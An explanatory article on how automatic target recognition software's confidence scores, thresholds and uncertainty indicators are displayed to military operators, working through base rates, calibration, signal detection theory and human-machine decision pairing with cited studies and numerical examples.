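# Displaying machine confidence and uncertainty to weapon and targeting operators

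## What a targeting display can say about the machine's certainty

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in images from cameras, thermal sights and radar and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or armed person. When a person makes the final judgment, engineers call it aided target recognition (AiTR). The operator receives the software's output as a box around an object, a text label, a map symbol or a spoken warning. The software makes mistakes, so designers can add a sign of how certain each output is, such as a percentage, an amber light in place of a red one, a faded symbol, or an ellipse around a ship's estimated position. They hope that operators will trust the machine when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers test whether operators do so.

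Uncertainty means whatever remains unknown about an object's identity, position or intent, whether or not the display shows it. A detector can detect a person with near certainty and still give no information about whether that person is hostile. *Augmented Target Recognition Display Recommendations* (Larkin, Geuss and colleagues, 2020), a US Army Research Laboratory article in the journal of the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), gives the example of people who hide a weapon or suddenly draw one, which changes the threat even if the software performs as well as before.

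### From sensor to screen

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage design for radar images to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. Pre-screening quickly scans a large scene and discards regions that obviously hold no target. Discrimination examines the remaining regions more closely and removes natural clutter that resembles a target. Classification then extracts features, such as the pattern of strong reflections, and assigns a category or even a specific model. An analyst who sees only the final labels cannot tell whether an unlabeled patch of ground was empty or held a target that the software discarded during pre-screening.

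Detectors for camera images do similar work with a neural network. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), a study of aircraft landing aids with co-authors from Airbus, describes the steps. The network can propose thousands of boxes for one image. It gives each box coordinates, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for the presence of any object, and a probability for each class. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the class probability.

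Suppose a vehicle is half hidden at the edge of a wood. The network gives the box around it an objectness of 0.9 and class probabilities of 0.55 for truck, 0.40 for missile launcher and 0.05 for tank. The confidence score for "truck" is 0.9 × 0.55, or just under 0.50. A step called non-maximum suppression compares overlapping boxes and deletes the less confident ones. The software then compares the remaining scores with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the operator sees a box labelled "truck". If it is 0.5, the operator sees no box. Either way, the display doesn't show that the network gave "missile launcher" a probability of 0.40.

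A display could keep some of that information by showing a prediction set, which lists every label the software cannot rule out at a chosen level, say 95%, instead of one best guess. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described prediction sets at a 2022 workshop about AI in the US Army, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises. His example was a grainy picture of an animal that might be a squirrel, a weasel or a muskrat but is certainly not a truck. For the vehicle at the treeline, the set might be "truck or launcher", which gives the operator a reason to keep looking.

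The threshold deserves attention because it settles a question of values before the operator looks at anything. Developers commonly fix it at 0.3 or 0.5, according to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), and *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that anyone who deploys a detector has to pick some value. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) gives the rule for picking it well. If $P_{TP}$ and $P_{FP}$ are the probabilities that a detection with score $s$ is true or false, and $C_{FN}$ and $C_{FP}$ are the costs of rejecting a true detection and accepting a false one, the best threshold is the lowest score at which

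$$\frac{P_{TP}(s)}{P_{FP}(s)} \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}.$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false detection, the software should show anything with at least a 20% chance of being real. If a false detection is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 90%. The best threshold can also change with distance, since a detector's scores may be off by different amounts for near and far objects. These thresholds assume true probabilities, which raw scores may not be. Zouzou and colleagues warn that the confidence score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and has no statistical guarantee.

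The screen's designer also removes some information about the machine's certainty. If the display draws the same plain box around every target that scores above 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 look identical, and a target that scores 0.49 gets no box. Larkin and colleagues worry that a soldier will then give equal attention to targets that look alike, unaware that one is a near-certain threat and another a weak guess.

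### Noise, and objects the machine never learned

An output can be uncertain because of random noise in the data, such as dust, blur, radar speckle or a figure only a few pixels tall. A closer or longer look usually helps. An output can also be uncertain because the object resembles nothing in the software's training data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, which Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, define as uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A sharper picture of an unfamiliar vehicle may not reduce it.

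An ordinary classifier doesn't show when an object is outside the classes it was trained on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that traditional methods put every object into one of those classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026) writes the output formally as $p(y \mid \mathbf{x}, y \in \mathcal{C})$, the probability of class $y$ given the image $\mathbf{x}$ and given that the object belongs to the list of known classes $\mathcal{C}$. These probabilities must add up to one. If the list holds only trucks, tanks and launchers, the classifier has to label a combine harvester as one of them, and it may give that label a high score. "Truck, 95%" therefore means a 95% probability that the object is a truck if it is on the list, and a display almost never has room for that condition.

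Open-set recognition tries to fix this by adding a separate score for whether the object belongs to any known class. A low top probability can't replace that score, because classifier probabilities are an unreliable way to spot unknown classes, according to the review of earlier work in *Known Meets Unknown* (2025). Another method, the deep ensemble, trains several networks and measures how much their outputs disagree, but Zouzou and colleagues consider the computation required a serious obstacle to real-time use. Recognizing unknown objects matters more in war than in most other settings because opponents try to look unfamiliar. In the Army Research Laboratory briefing *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, Tweedell describes current software for small arms as brittle and notes that target recognition can fail when adversaries change their appearance or tactics.

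An operator who reads "60%" cannot tell from the number whether the uncertainty comes from noise or from an object unlike the training data. Waiting for the target to come closer is sensible if the cause is noise, but if the object is unlike the training data, it may be better to disregard the machine's label.

### One case and many cases

A confidence score applies to a single output, while reliability is how often a system is right over many cases. A system that is right nine times in ten can still return a score of 0.55 for a particular vehicle, and an unreliable system can return 0.99. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the system is right, so that about 80% of outputs scored 0.80 are correct. Whether a real system's scores are calibrated has to be measured.

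Averages can also hide a group of cases where the system always fails. In the National Academies summary, Roth made this point about prediction sets with a 95% guarantee. The guarantee applies to all cases taken together, so the sets could miss the correct answer every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of cases. The software could therefore fail on every launcher of a rare type and still meet the published figure. The guarantee also no longer holds when new data differ from the old, which is likely in a new theatre of war.

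### Five kinds of indicator

A binary alert is either on or off. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a traffic display whose border turned red when the software predicted that another aircraft would come too close. A graded alert, called a likelihood alarm in the research literature, has three or more levels of likelihood. In the graded version of this display, the border turned amber when an aircraft's predicted distance was near the three-mile limit, where a near miss is hard to tell from a real conflict.

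A display can show confidence as a numerical score, usually a percentage beside the box. The score gives more information than a light does, but Larkin and colleagues expect it to burden viewers, who have to read it as a separate feature and mentally match it to the right target.

A display can show certainty through the appearance of a symbol. In soft highlighting, which Larkin and colleagues favour, each detected person glows faintly, and the glow becomes brighter, larger or more opaque as the probability of a threat rises. Gardony and colleagues put a small gauge above the box, running from certainly friendly to certainly enemy. One version was a bar that filled in proportion, and the other was a row of ten dots, which rounded 75% up to eight dots and 33% down to three. On maps, designers can fade or blur a symbol, or draw an ellipse around a track (the system's record of one moving object's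 estimated position, course and identity) to mark the area where the object probably is. A soft glow does not necessarily indicate the level of certainty. An earlier experiment by Gardony's group, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), compared a hard box with a soft glow and varied neither with certainty.

The remaining kind is a statement of the system's overall reliability in a manual, a briefing or a corner of the screen, such as "This system identifies vehicles correctly in 75% of cases." Because the statement is the same for every object, it can help operators set a general level of caution but not decide which label to doubt. Operators also form their own estimate as they watch the system succeed and fail. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) lists three separate influences on trust: the accuracy that developers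 state, the accuracy that users observe, and the confidence score on each prediction.

### Counting errors and describing responses

An alert on a real target is a hit, and an alert on anything else is a false alarm. If there is no alert, a real target is a miss and anything else is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real targets that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that do. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, the binary alert fired on 36 of 46 real conflicts (a hit rate of 78%) and 10 of 34 harmless aircraft (a false alarm rate of 29%). When they lowered the threshold in their second experiment, the hit rate rose to 91% and the false alarm rate to 47%.

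In the first experiment, their graded alert had a hit rate of 64% and a false alarm rate of 19% when only red counted as an alert, and 85% and 50% when amber, the middle level, also counted. A three-level alert therefore contains two thresholds, and the pilot chooses which to act on. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that mark real targets, can't be calculated from these rates alone because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are real targets.

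Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two operator responses. Compliance is acting when the machine gives an alert, as when a crew turns to a track because its symbol has gone red. Reliance is holding off when the machine gives no alert, as when a crew attends to other work because no symbol is red. Dependence covers both and is the general extent to which an operator follows the machine's advice.

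Behaviour is an imperfect guide to trust. An operator may follow an alert out of habit, or under orders, while privately doubting it. Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts a system and how well it performs. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance in principle but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how frequently users agree with the software. An experiment that reports higher trust may therefore have measured only more frequent agreement.

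### Who reads the display, and how fast

A rifleman looking through a sight or a headset has only seconds to respond. In the 2022 experiment by Gardony's group, a simulated soldier appeared 50 or 100 metres away and reached the participant's line in about 16 or 22 seconds. When the group later shortened the distance and added points and other game elements to hurry participants, the average response time was 3.3 seconds.

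An air defence crew follows tracks of aircraft and missiles on a console and may have between a few seconds and several minutes to decide. A submarine officer often works from passive sonar, which gives the direction of a sound far more readily than its distance, so a reliable estimate of another vessel's position can take many minutes. A drone controller supervises one or more aircraft and can sometimes watch a place for hours, but has much less time if the target is moving. A targeting analyst at a headquarters works with images, intercepted communications and databases, and may have days to check a proposed target.

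A person with three seconds can probably take in a colour or a brightness and little else, while an analyst with a day could ask for the full list of class probabilities, the original image and the system's test record. Findings from one of these jobs may not apply to the other.

### What can happen when the display shows certainty

Designers want better calibrated trust, in which operators follow strong outputs more readily than weak ones and make better decisions. Neglect means that operators act as they would have without the indicator. Misreading means that they use it but take it for something else. Larkin and colleagues cite the cone that forecasters draw around a hurricane's possible path, which widens because the path becomes less certain but which many viewers take for a growing storm. Operators could similarly mistake an ellipse around a submarine track for the vessel's size or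 the reach of its weapons. False precision means presenting or reading a figure as more exact than the evidence allows, for instance treating 72% as meaningfully safer than 68% when both came from an untested network.

Different kinds of study are suited to different parts of the question. Software tests show whether a confidence score is reliable, but they don't involve operators. Laboratory experiments can isolate the indicator's effect by changing nothing else, but they usually use students and low stakes. Simulator studies can use soldiers and trained crews, who bring relevant habits, but their decisions have no lethal consequences. Surveys record what people expect they would do. Wartime records cover real decisions but seldom allow comparison with the same decision made using a different display.

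## Theory: what a score or an alert is worth to an ideal operator

Decision theory starts from an imaginary operator who knows how often the detector is wrong, how common targets are and how bad each kind of mistake is, and who combines all this correctly. No real operator does this, but the ideal operator's results show the most an indicator can be worth, and researchers can then measure how much of that value real people obtain.

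### From hit rate to predictive value

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and it scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It alerts on 18 launchers (90% of 20) and 49 other vehicles (5% of 980). Of the 67 alerts the operator sees, 18 mark launchers, so the PPV is 18/67, or 27%. If the detector scans a sector where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, with the same hit and false alarm rates, it gives 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, and the PPV is 82%.

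Bayes' rule puts this in general form. If $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false alarm rate and $b$ the base rate, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Hb}{Hb + F(1-b)}.$$

The same rule is easier to use in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{H}{F} \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

The detector contributes only the likelihood ratio $H/F$, which is 0.90/0.05 = 18 here. In the sparse sector, the odds of a launcher are 1 to 49 before the alert and 18 to 49 after it, which is a probability of 27%, as before. In the dense sector, the odds are 1 to 4 before the alert and 18 to 4 after it.

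Silence works the same way, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or roughly one ninth. The detector stays silent on 933 vehicles in the sparse sector, and 2 of them are launchers (0.2%). In the dense sector it stays silent on 780, and 20 are launchers (2.6%). Silence is therefore safer to rely on in the sparse sector, where alerts are less believable.

Overall accuracy, the usual summary figure, does not show any of this. The detector is right about 94.9% of vehicles in the sparse sector and 94.0% in the dense one, although the PPV is three times as high in the dense sector. A detector that never gave an alert would be more accurate in the sparse sector, at 98%.

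The PPV varies even more with a weaker detector. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, simulated a chemical plant alarm with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. As they varied the base rate from 5% to 80%, the PPV rose from 10% to 90%. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, point out that hit and false alarm rates stay the same as long as the detector, the targets and the background do, so a developer can measure and report them. But the decision whether to act on an alert depends on the PPV, which nobody can put in a manual without knowing where the system will be used.

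A repeated alert raises the odds again only if it brings new evidence. If the detector's errors on two looks at a vehicle were independent, two alerts in the sparse sector would each multiply the odds by 18, bringing the probability of a launcher to 87%. But if the detector mistook the outline of a farm trailer for a launcher, it will probably make the same error from the same angle a second later, so the repeated alert adds almost no evidence.

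### Scores carry the base rate of their training data

A percentage beside a box looks like a PPV for that one object, but whether it is one depends on the mix of images the software learned from. Developers often can't train on the real mix, because they don't know it or it has too few examples of the rare class. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers it reasonable to train on equal numbers of each class when the future base rate is unknown, as long as someone corrects the outputs later.

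Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles gives a new vehicle a launcher score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, so the whole factor of 9 comes from the image. In a sector where 2% of vehicles are launchers, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%.

| Score from a classifier trained on equal classes | Probability where 20% of objects are targets | Probability where 2% are targets |
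|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 95% |

In the sparse sector, a score of 0.98 corresponds to even odds and 0.999 to near certainty, but a display that rounds to the nearest ten per cent would show both as 100%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes. If $s_i$ is the score for class $i$, $t_i$ its share of the training data and $b_i$ its share of the objects in the field, the corrected probability is

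$$p_i = \frac{(b_i/t_i)\,s_i}{\sum_j (b_j/t_j)\,s_j}.$$

The software multiplies each score by the ratio of the new share to the old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the vehicle above, the launcher score becomes 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036 and the other score 1.96 × 0.10 = 0.196. After rescaling, the launcher score is about 16%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that this correction is necessary even if the classifier's scores were perfectly calibrated in its training conditions. A 90% score could therefore be right about one time in six at the front, even if the vendor truthfully reported that it was right nine times in ten during trials.

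The formula assumes that only the class proportions have changed. Launchers in the field must look like launchers in the training data, and the same must be true of everything that isn't a launcher. Camouflage nets violate this assumption by changing how launchers look, and inflatable decoys violate it by changing how the non-launcher class looks. Careless data collection can violate it too. Saerens and colleagues point out that the assumption holds if developers chose their training examples by class alone. Developers did not do this if, for example, their launcher images came from a sunny test range and their truck images from a wet road.

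Correcting the scores also requires knowing the new class proportions, which Saerens and colleagues estimate from the unlabelled field data. Their procedure starts with the training proportions, corrects every score, averages the corrected scores for each class to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it in a simulation, using a network trained on two equally common classes and test sets in which one class made up 10% of cases. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7% on average. Accuracy rose from 90.1% without correction to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true proportions.

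Despite that gain in accuracy, the probabilities are still wrong. With a true base rate of 10%, a raw score of 0.90 should become 50%, but with the estimate of 14.7% it becomes 61%. An operator who reads the number would still be too confident, although most of the labels are now right.

According to Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, the looped procedure also needs calibrated probabilities for every class, which most existing classifiers, including deep neural networks, don't give. Zhang and colleagues propose a method with weaker requirements. It first accepts the labels the classifier is most confident about and counts the classes among them, then works through the less confident cases, updating the count after each one. It did better than the looped procedure on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits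 and one of everyday objects. Those tests don't show how well it would work on radar images of an enemy who hides.

Correcting the score can also lead an operator to count the base rate twice. A corrected score of 16% already includes an estimate of how common launchers are, which may have come from an intelligence officer. An operator who knows that launchers are rare might discount the 16% for that reason, and applying the 2% base rate a second time would reduce it to less than 0.5%. To use the score properly, an operator has to know whether the software has already allowed for the base rate.

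### Sensitivity, criterion and the cost of each error

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s, and it covers any yes-or-no judgment from noisy evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model. The observer, a person or a machine, reduces the evidence to one number. That number varies from occasion to occasion but tends to be higher when a target is present. On a graph, the values without a target and the values with one form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The observer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "yes" when the number is above it.

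Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the two rates as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 is guesswork and a $d'$ of 5 is nearly perfect. The detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a $d'$ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9.

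Moving the criterion changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not sensitivity. The same detector could run at a 95% hit rate with 10% false alarms, or at about 73% with 1%. Among 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, the looser setting gives 19 true alerts and 98 false ones (PPV 16%), and the stricter one gives about 15 and 10 (PPV 60%). Wickens and Colcombe moved the criterion when they lowered the binary alert's threshold between their two experiments with pilots. The alert then went off more often but was hardly any better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, since its hit and false-alarm rates give a $d'$ of about 1.3 before the change and 1.4 after.

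The theory also fixes the best criterion once someone has put values on the outcomes. Let $C_M$ be what is lost by holding off when the target is real, compared with attacking it, and $C_W$ what is lost by attacking when it is not, compared with holding off. Landy's rule is to act when the odds of a real target are at least $C_W/C_M$. As a probability, the threshold for action is

$$p^* = \frac{C_W}{C_W + C_M}.$$

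The rule for what the operator should do about a displayed box has the same form as the rule for choosing which boxes a detector should display. If a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as letting a launcher go, the operator should attack only at a probability of 95% or more. Neither alert in the example reaches that threshold, since their PPVs are 27% and 82%. The threshold for turning a camera towards the vehicle is much lower. If a missed launcher is 20 times as bad as a wasted look, that threshold is just under 5%, so even the alert with a PPV of 27% justifies looking.

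Base rates and how bad each error is both move the criterion, sometimes in opposite directions. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener. Bombs are very rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence, but missing one is a disaster, which is a reason to stop a bag on slight evidence. In the sparse sector the odds against a launcher are 49 to 1, so if missing one were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the two effects would cancel and the best criterion would lie halfway between the curves. For an attack, both effects raise the criterion. If attacking something that isn't a launcher is 19 times as bad as missing one, the evidence has to favour "launcher" by 49 × 19, or 931 to 1, and a single alert favours it by only 18 to 1.

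The theory doesn't supply the costs, and they are easy to get wrong. Elkan found that the cost table for a well-known set of loan data counted some forgone profits as losses but measured other outcomes from a different baseline. Targeting staff could make the same mistake by counting a destroyed launcher as a gain of 10 and an escaped one as a loss of 10, although an escape leaves things as they were. If a wrongful attack counts as a loss of 190, the correct threshold for attacking is 95%, and counting the launcher twice lowers it to about 90%.

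The harm from an error also varies from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent transaction loses the amount of that transaction, so it should tolerate less doubt about a large payment than about a small one. Similarly, the probability threshold for attacking a vehicle should be higher beside a clinic than in an empty field, so a display whose symbol turns red at a fixed probability can't be right for both.

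Whatever the threshold, the operator has to compare it with a corrected score. An operator with a 90% threshold who acts on the uncorrected score of 0.90 in the sparse sector is attacking when the corrected score is 16%.

### What a binary alert discards

Take 1,000 contacts on a radar display, of which 100 are hostile, and a graded alert with two levels above silence.

| Alert | Hostile | Others | Share hostile |
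|---|---|---|---|
| Upper level | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| Lower level | 30 | 162 | 16% |
| Silence | 10 | 720 | 1% |

A binary alert that goes off at either level merges the top two rows. It marks 90 hostile contacts and 180 others, so its PPV is 33%. The operator can no longer tell a contact that is probably hostile from one that probably isn't.

Suppose the crew has time for 78 close checks, and a close check always shows whether a contact is hostile. With the graded alert, the crew checks the contacts at the upper level and finds 60 hostile ones. With the binary alert, it must pick 78 of the 270 marked contacts at random, and it finds 26 hostile ones on average. With no alert, it would find about 8.

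If the binary alert went off only at the upper level, the crew would also find 60. But this stricter alert does worse on a quieter day, when the crew has time to check more contacts and has to choose at random among those that did not set it off.

| Close checks available | Graded alert | Binary alert, low threshold | Binary alert, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 60 found | 26 found | 60 found |
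| 174 | 75 found | 58 found | 64 found |
| 270 | 90 found | 90 found | 68 found |

The graded alert equals or beats both versions at every workload. It spares the designer from guessing, months in advance, how busy the crew will be.

The benefit also depends on the action threshold. Suppose the crew can't check anything, and acting wrongly is as bad as missing a hostile contact, so $p^*$ is 50%. An ideal crew ignores the low-threshold binary alert, because its PPV is 33%, and misses all 100 hostile contacts. With the graded alert, it acts on the upper level, which leads to 18 wrongful actions and 40 misses, or 58 errors. If $p^*$ were 10%, the crew would act on both levels, and if it were 80%, on neither. In either case, the distinction between levels would change no decision and so be worth nothing. For an attack with a 95% threshold, the crew can use an alert like this one only to decide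 where to look first.

A numerical score also separates contacts within each level. How accurate the scores must be depends on how the crew uses them. If the crew is only deciding which contacts to check first, the scores just need to rank them correctly. Elkan notes that one common kind of classifier produces probabilities far too close to 0 or 1 but still tends to rank cases correctly. Such scores would help a crew limited to 78 checks choose which contacts to check, but they would mislead a commander who compares them with a 95% threshold.

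Extra detail can't harm an ideal operator, who can ignore it, but experiments with graded alerts have had mixed results on whether it helps real people.

### Operator and alarm as two detectors

The analysis so far has assumed that the operator sees only the alert. Usually the operator can also see the image, which makes them a second detector with their own sensitivity and criterion. Pollack and Madans first studied such pairs of detectors in 1964. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the pair as a single system. The alarm monitors its inputs and makes a preset decision. Once alerted, the human can examine the data, confirm or reject that decision, and act.

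Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the version that became standard, Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model. The alarm gives its verdict first. The operator then uses one criterion for the image if there was an alert and a stricter one if there was silence. With equal costs, the evidence in the image must favour "target" by at least

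$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a target given the alarm's verdict. The better the alarm, the further apart the two criteria should lie. The hit rate of the pair is then

$$H_{\text{pair}} = H_{\text{alarm}}\,H_{\text{op}|\text{alert}} + (1-H_{\text{alarm}})\,H_{\text{op}|\text{silence}},$$

and the false alarm rate follows in the same way.

We can apply this to the dense sector, where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and assume the operator has a $d'$ of 1.5, much lower than the detector's 2.9. A vehicle that triggers an alert has an 82% probability of being a launcher, so the ideal operator confirms the alert unless the image favours a non-launcher by more than 4.5 to 1. The probability is 2.6% for a vehicle that triggers no alert, so the operator calls it a launcher only if the image favours one by more than 38 to 1. This operator confirms 173 of the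 180 true alerts, rejects 16 of the 40 false ones, and finds about one of the 20 launchers that the detector missed.

An ideal operator corrects few of the machine's misses because, with an image this poor, overruling a good detector more often when it gives no alert would produce more false alarms than finds. A clearer image improves the ratio of finds to false alarms. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the operator's choice depends less on the machine's classification as the operator's own sensitivity rises.

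Bartlett and McCarley also set out cruder strategies that people might follow. Applied to the same 1,000 vehicles, with a miss and a false alarm counting equally, the models give these expected errors:

| Strategy | Errors |
|---|---|
| Operator judges alone | 151 |
| Operator tosses a coin whenever the two disagree | 106 |
| Operator gives way in 94% of disagreements, matching the detector's accuracy | 65 |
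| Operator always follows the detector | 60 |
| Operator sets the ideal criterion after each alert or silence | 51 |
| Operator ideally weighs the detector's full evidence against the image | 38 |

The last line is the ideal use of a confidence score. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the sensitivity of the pair is

$$d'_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{d'^2_{\text{op}} + d'^2_{\text{alarm}}},$$

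or about 3.3 here. Going from an alert to a score thus removes 13 of 51 errors. Choosing a better threshold for the binary alert would remove only about two. The coin toss is a warning in the other direction, since an operator who treats a much better detector as an equal makes more errors than one who simply obeys it.

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold where the alarm performs best by itself, which isn't the best setting for the alarm and operator together. In the radar example, if both kinds of error count equally, the alarm by itself makes 58 errors when it goes off only at the upper level and 190 when it goes off at both. But a crew with time for 270 close checks finds 90 hostile contacts with the lower threshold and only 68 with the higher one. Sorkin and Woods concluded from their analysis that designers could gain a great deal by setting the alarm according to the operator's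 workload.

### When human and machine use the same evidence

The figures in the last table depend on independence. An operator and a detector who study the same thermal image don't have it, because the dust that blurs the picture blurs it for both. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this by treating human and alarm as partially correlated channels. For two observers of equal sensitivity $d'$ whose noise has correlation $\rho$, the ideal combination reaches

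$$d'_{\text{pair}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

If the operator and the machine each have a $d'$ of 1.5 and targets are as common as non-targets, each alone is right 77% of the time. Together they are right 86% of the time if their evidence is independent, 81% if its correlation is 0.5, and still 77% if it is identical.

Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the prediction in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. Participants and an automated alarm monitored for abnormal states using information that was independent, partly shared or fully shared, while the participants also did a tracking task. The pair's sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

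If the picture is hazy and the software returns a score of 0.55, the haze may also be the reason for the low score. In that case, an operator who lowers their estimate once for the haze and again for the score has counted the same evidence twice. Agreement can also mislead when an operator and a classifier both identify a launcher from the same few pixels, because the classifier's result adds much less evidence than a radar return or an intercepted radio call would.

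The display itself can create some of this overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures overlap as the rate at which human and machine are wrong together, minus the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. If each is wrong in 20% of cases, both would be wrong in 4% by chance, so if both are actually wrong in 12%, the overlap is 8 percentage points. According to the paper, assistance can make people more accurate where the machine is right and less accurate where it is wrong. Their average accuracy may stay the same while they lose the independent judgment that could have caught the machine's errors. This can happen to an operator who sees "launcher, 90%" before looking at the vehicle.

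According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), two observers who are each right 80% of the time can gain accuracy from sharing their judgments only if their errors correlate below 0.8, and the limit becomes stricter as accuracy rises. In the bell-curve model above, the gain also shrinks steadily as the correlation rises, but it disappears only at a correlation of 1, so the exact cut-off probably reflects the paper's assumptions about confidence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a gain, and that current models don't naturally have the necessary pattern of errors on a range of forecasting problems. Nobody has shown that target recognition software does better.

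### What theory cannot say about people

*Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that signal detection theory divides the world into signal and noise, with nothing in between. That division suits the question of whether a launcher is present better than the question of whether a person is hostile. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, or may be deciding at that moment whether to shoot. A probability of 80% has no clear meaning until someone defines what it is a probability of.

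The model also assumes that the operator has information real operators lack, namely the base rate, the error rates and a settled weighting of each kind of error. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, note that identifying military contacts can require operators to combine several cues and adjust their criteria to base rates. A crew new to a sector may have no base rate to adjust to, and how far people adjust to one they do know is an empirical question. The model also ignores the time and effort of reading the display, so in the model a rifleman with three seconds benefits as much from a percentage as an analyst with a day.

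The theory also cannot predict how far people will fall short of the ideal. Botzer and colleagues call it a robust finding that people move their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers can fit the contingent criterion model to this behaviour by estimating the criteria from the data. Bartlett and McCarley object that the model then predicts nothing, since only the ideal version fixes the criteria in advance. They add that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce similar shifts, so one cannot infer from the shifts how people reach their decisions.

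The shortfall also varies with conditions, so designers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid. They fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which the aid could have helped most.

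## Tests of the machines: whether the displayed number is accurate

The ideal operator can correct a score for the base rate only if the score was calibrated in the first place. Engineers can check this without an operator by running the software on images whose contents they know, grouping the outputs by score, and counting how many in each group were correct.

### Measuring calibration

*Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025), a study of software that finds tables in research papers, gives the formal definition. A model is calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

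$$\mathbb{P}[\widehat{Y} = Y \mid \widehat{P} = p] = p,$$

where $\widehat{Y}$ is the model's label, $Y$ the true label and $\widehat{P}$ the confidence score. Few outputs have exactly the same score, so engineers group them into ranges called bins. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on a set of test images.

| Score range | Boxes | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
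| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.064 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. All five points for this detector lie below it, so it is overconfident.

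Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $N$ outputs sorted into $M$ bins, *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) writes it as

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $acc$ the share that were correct and $conf$ their average score. The last column of the table adds up to 0.139, so the scores are off by about 14 percentage points on average.

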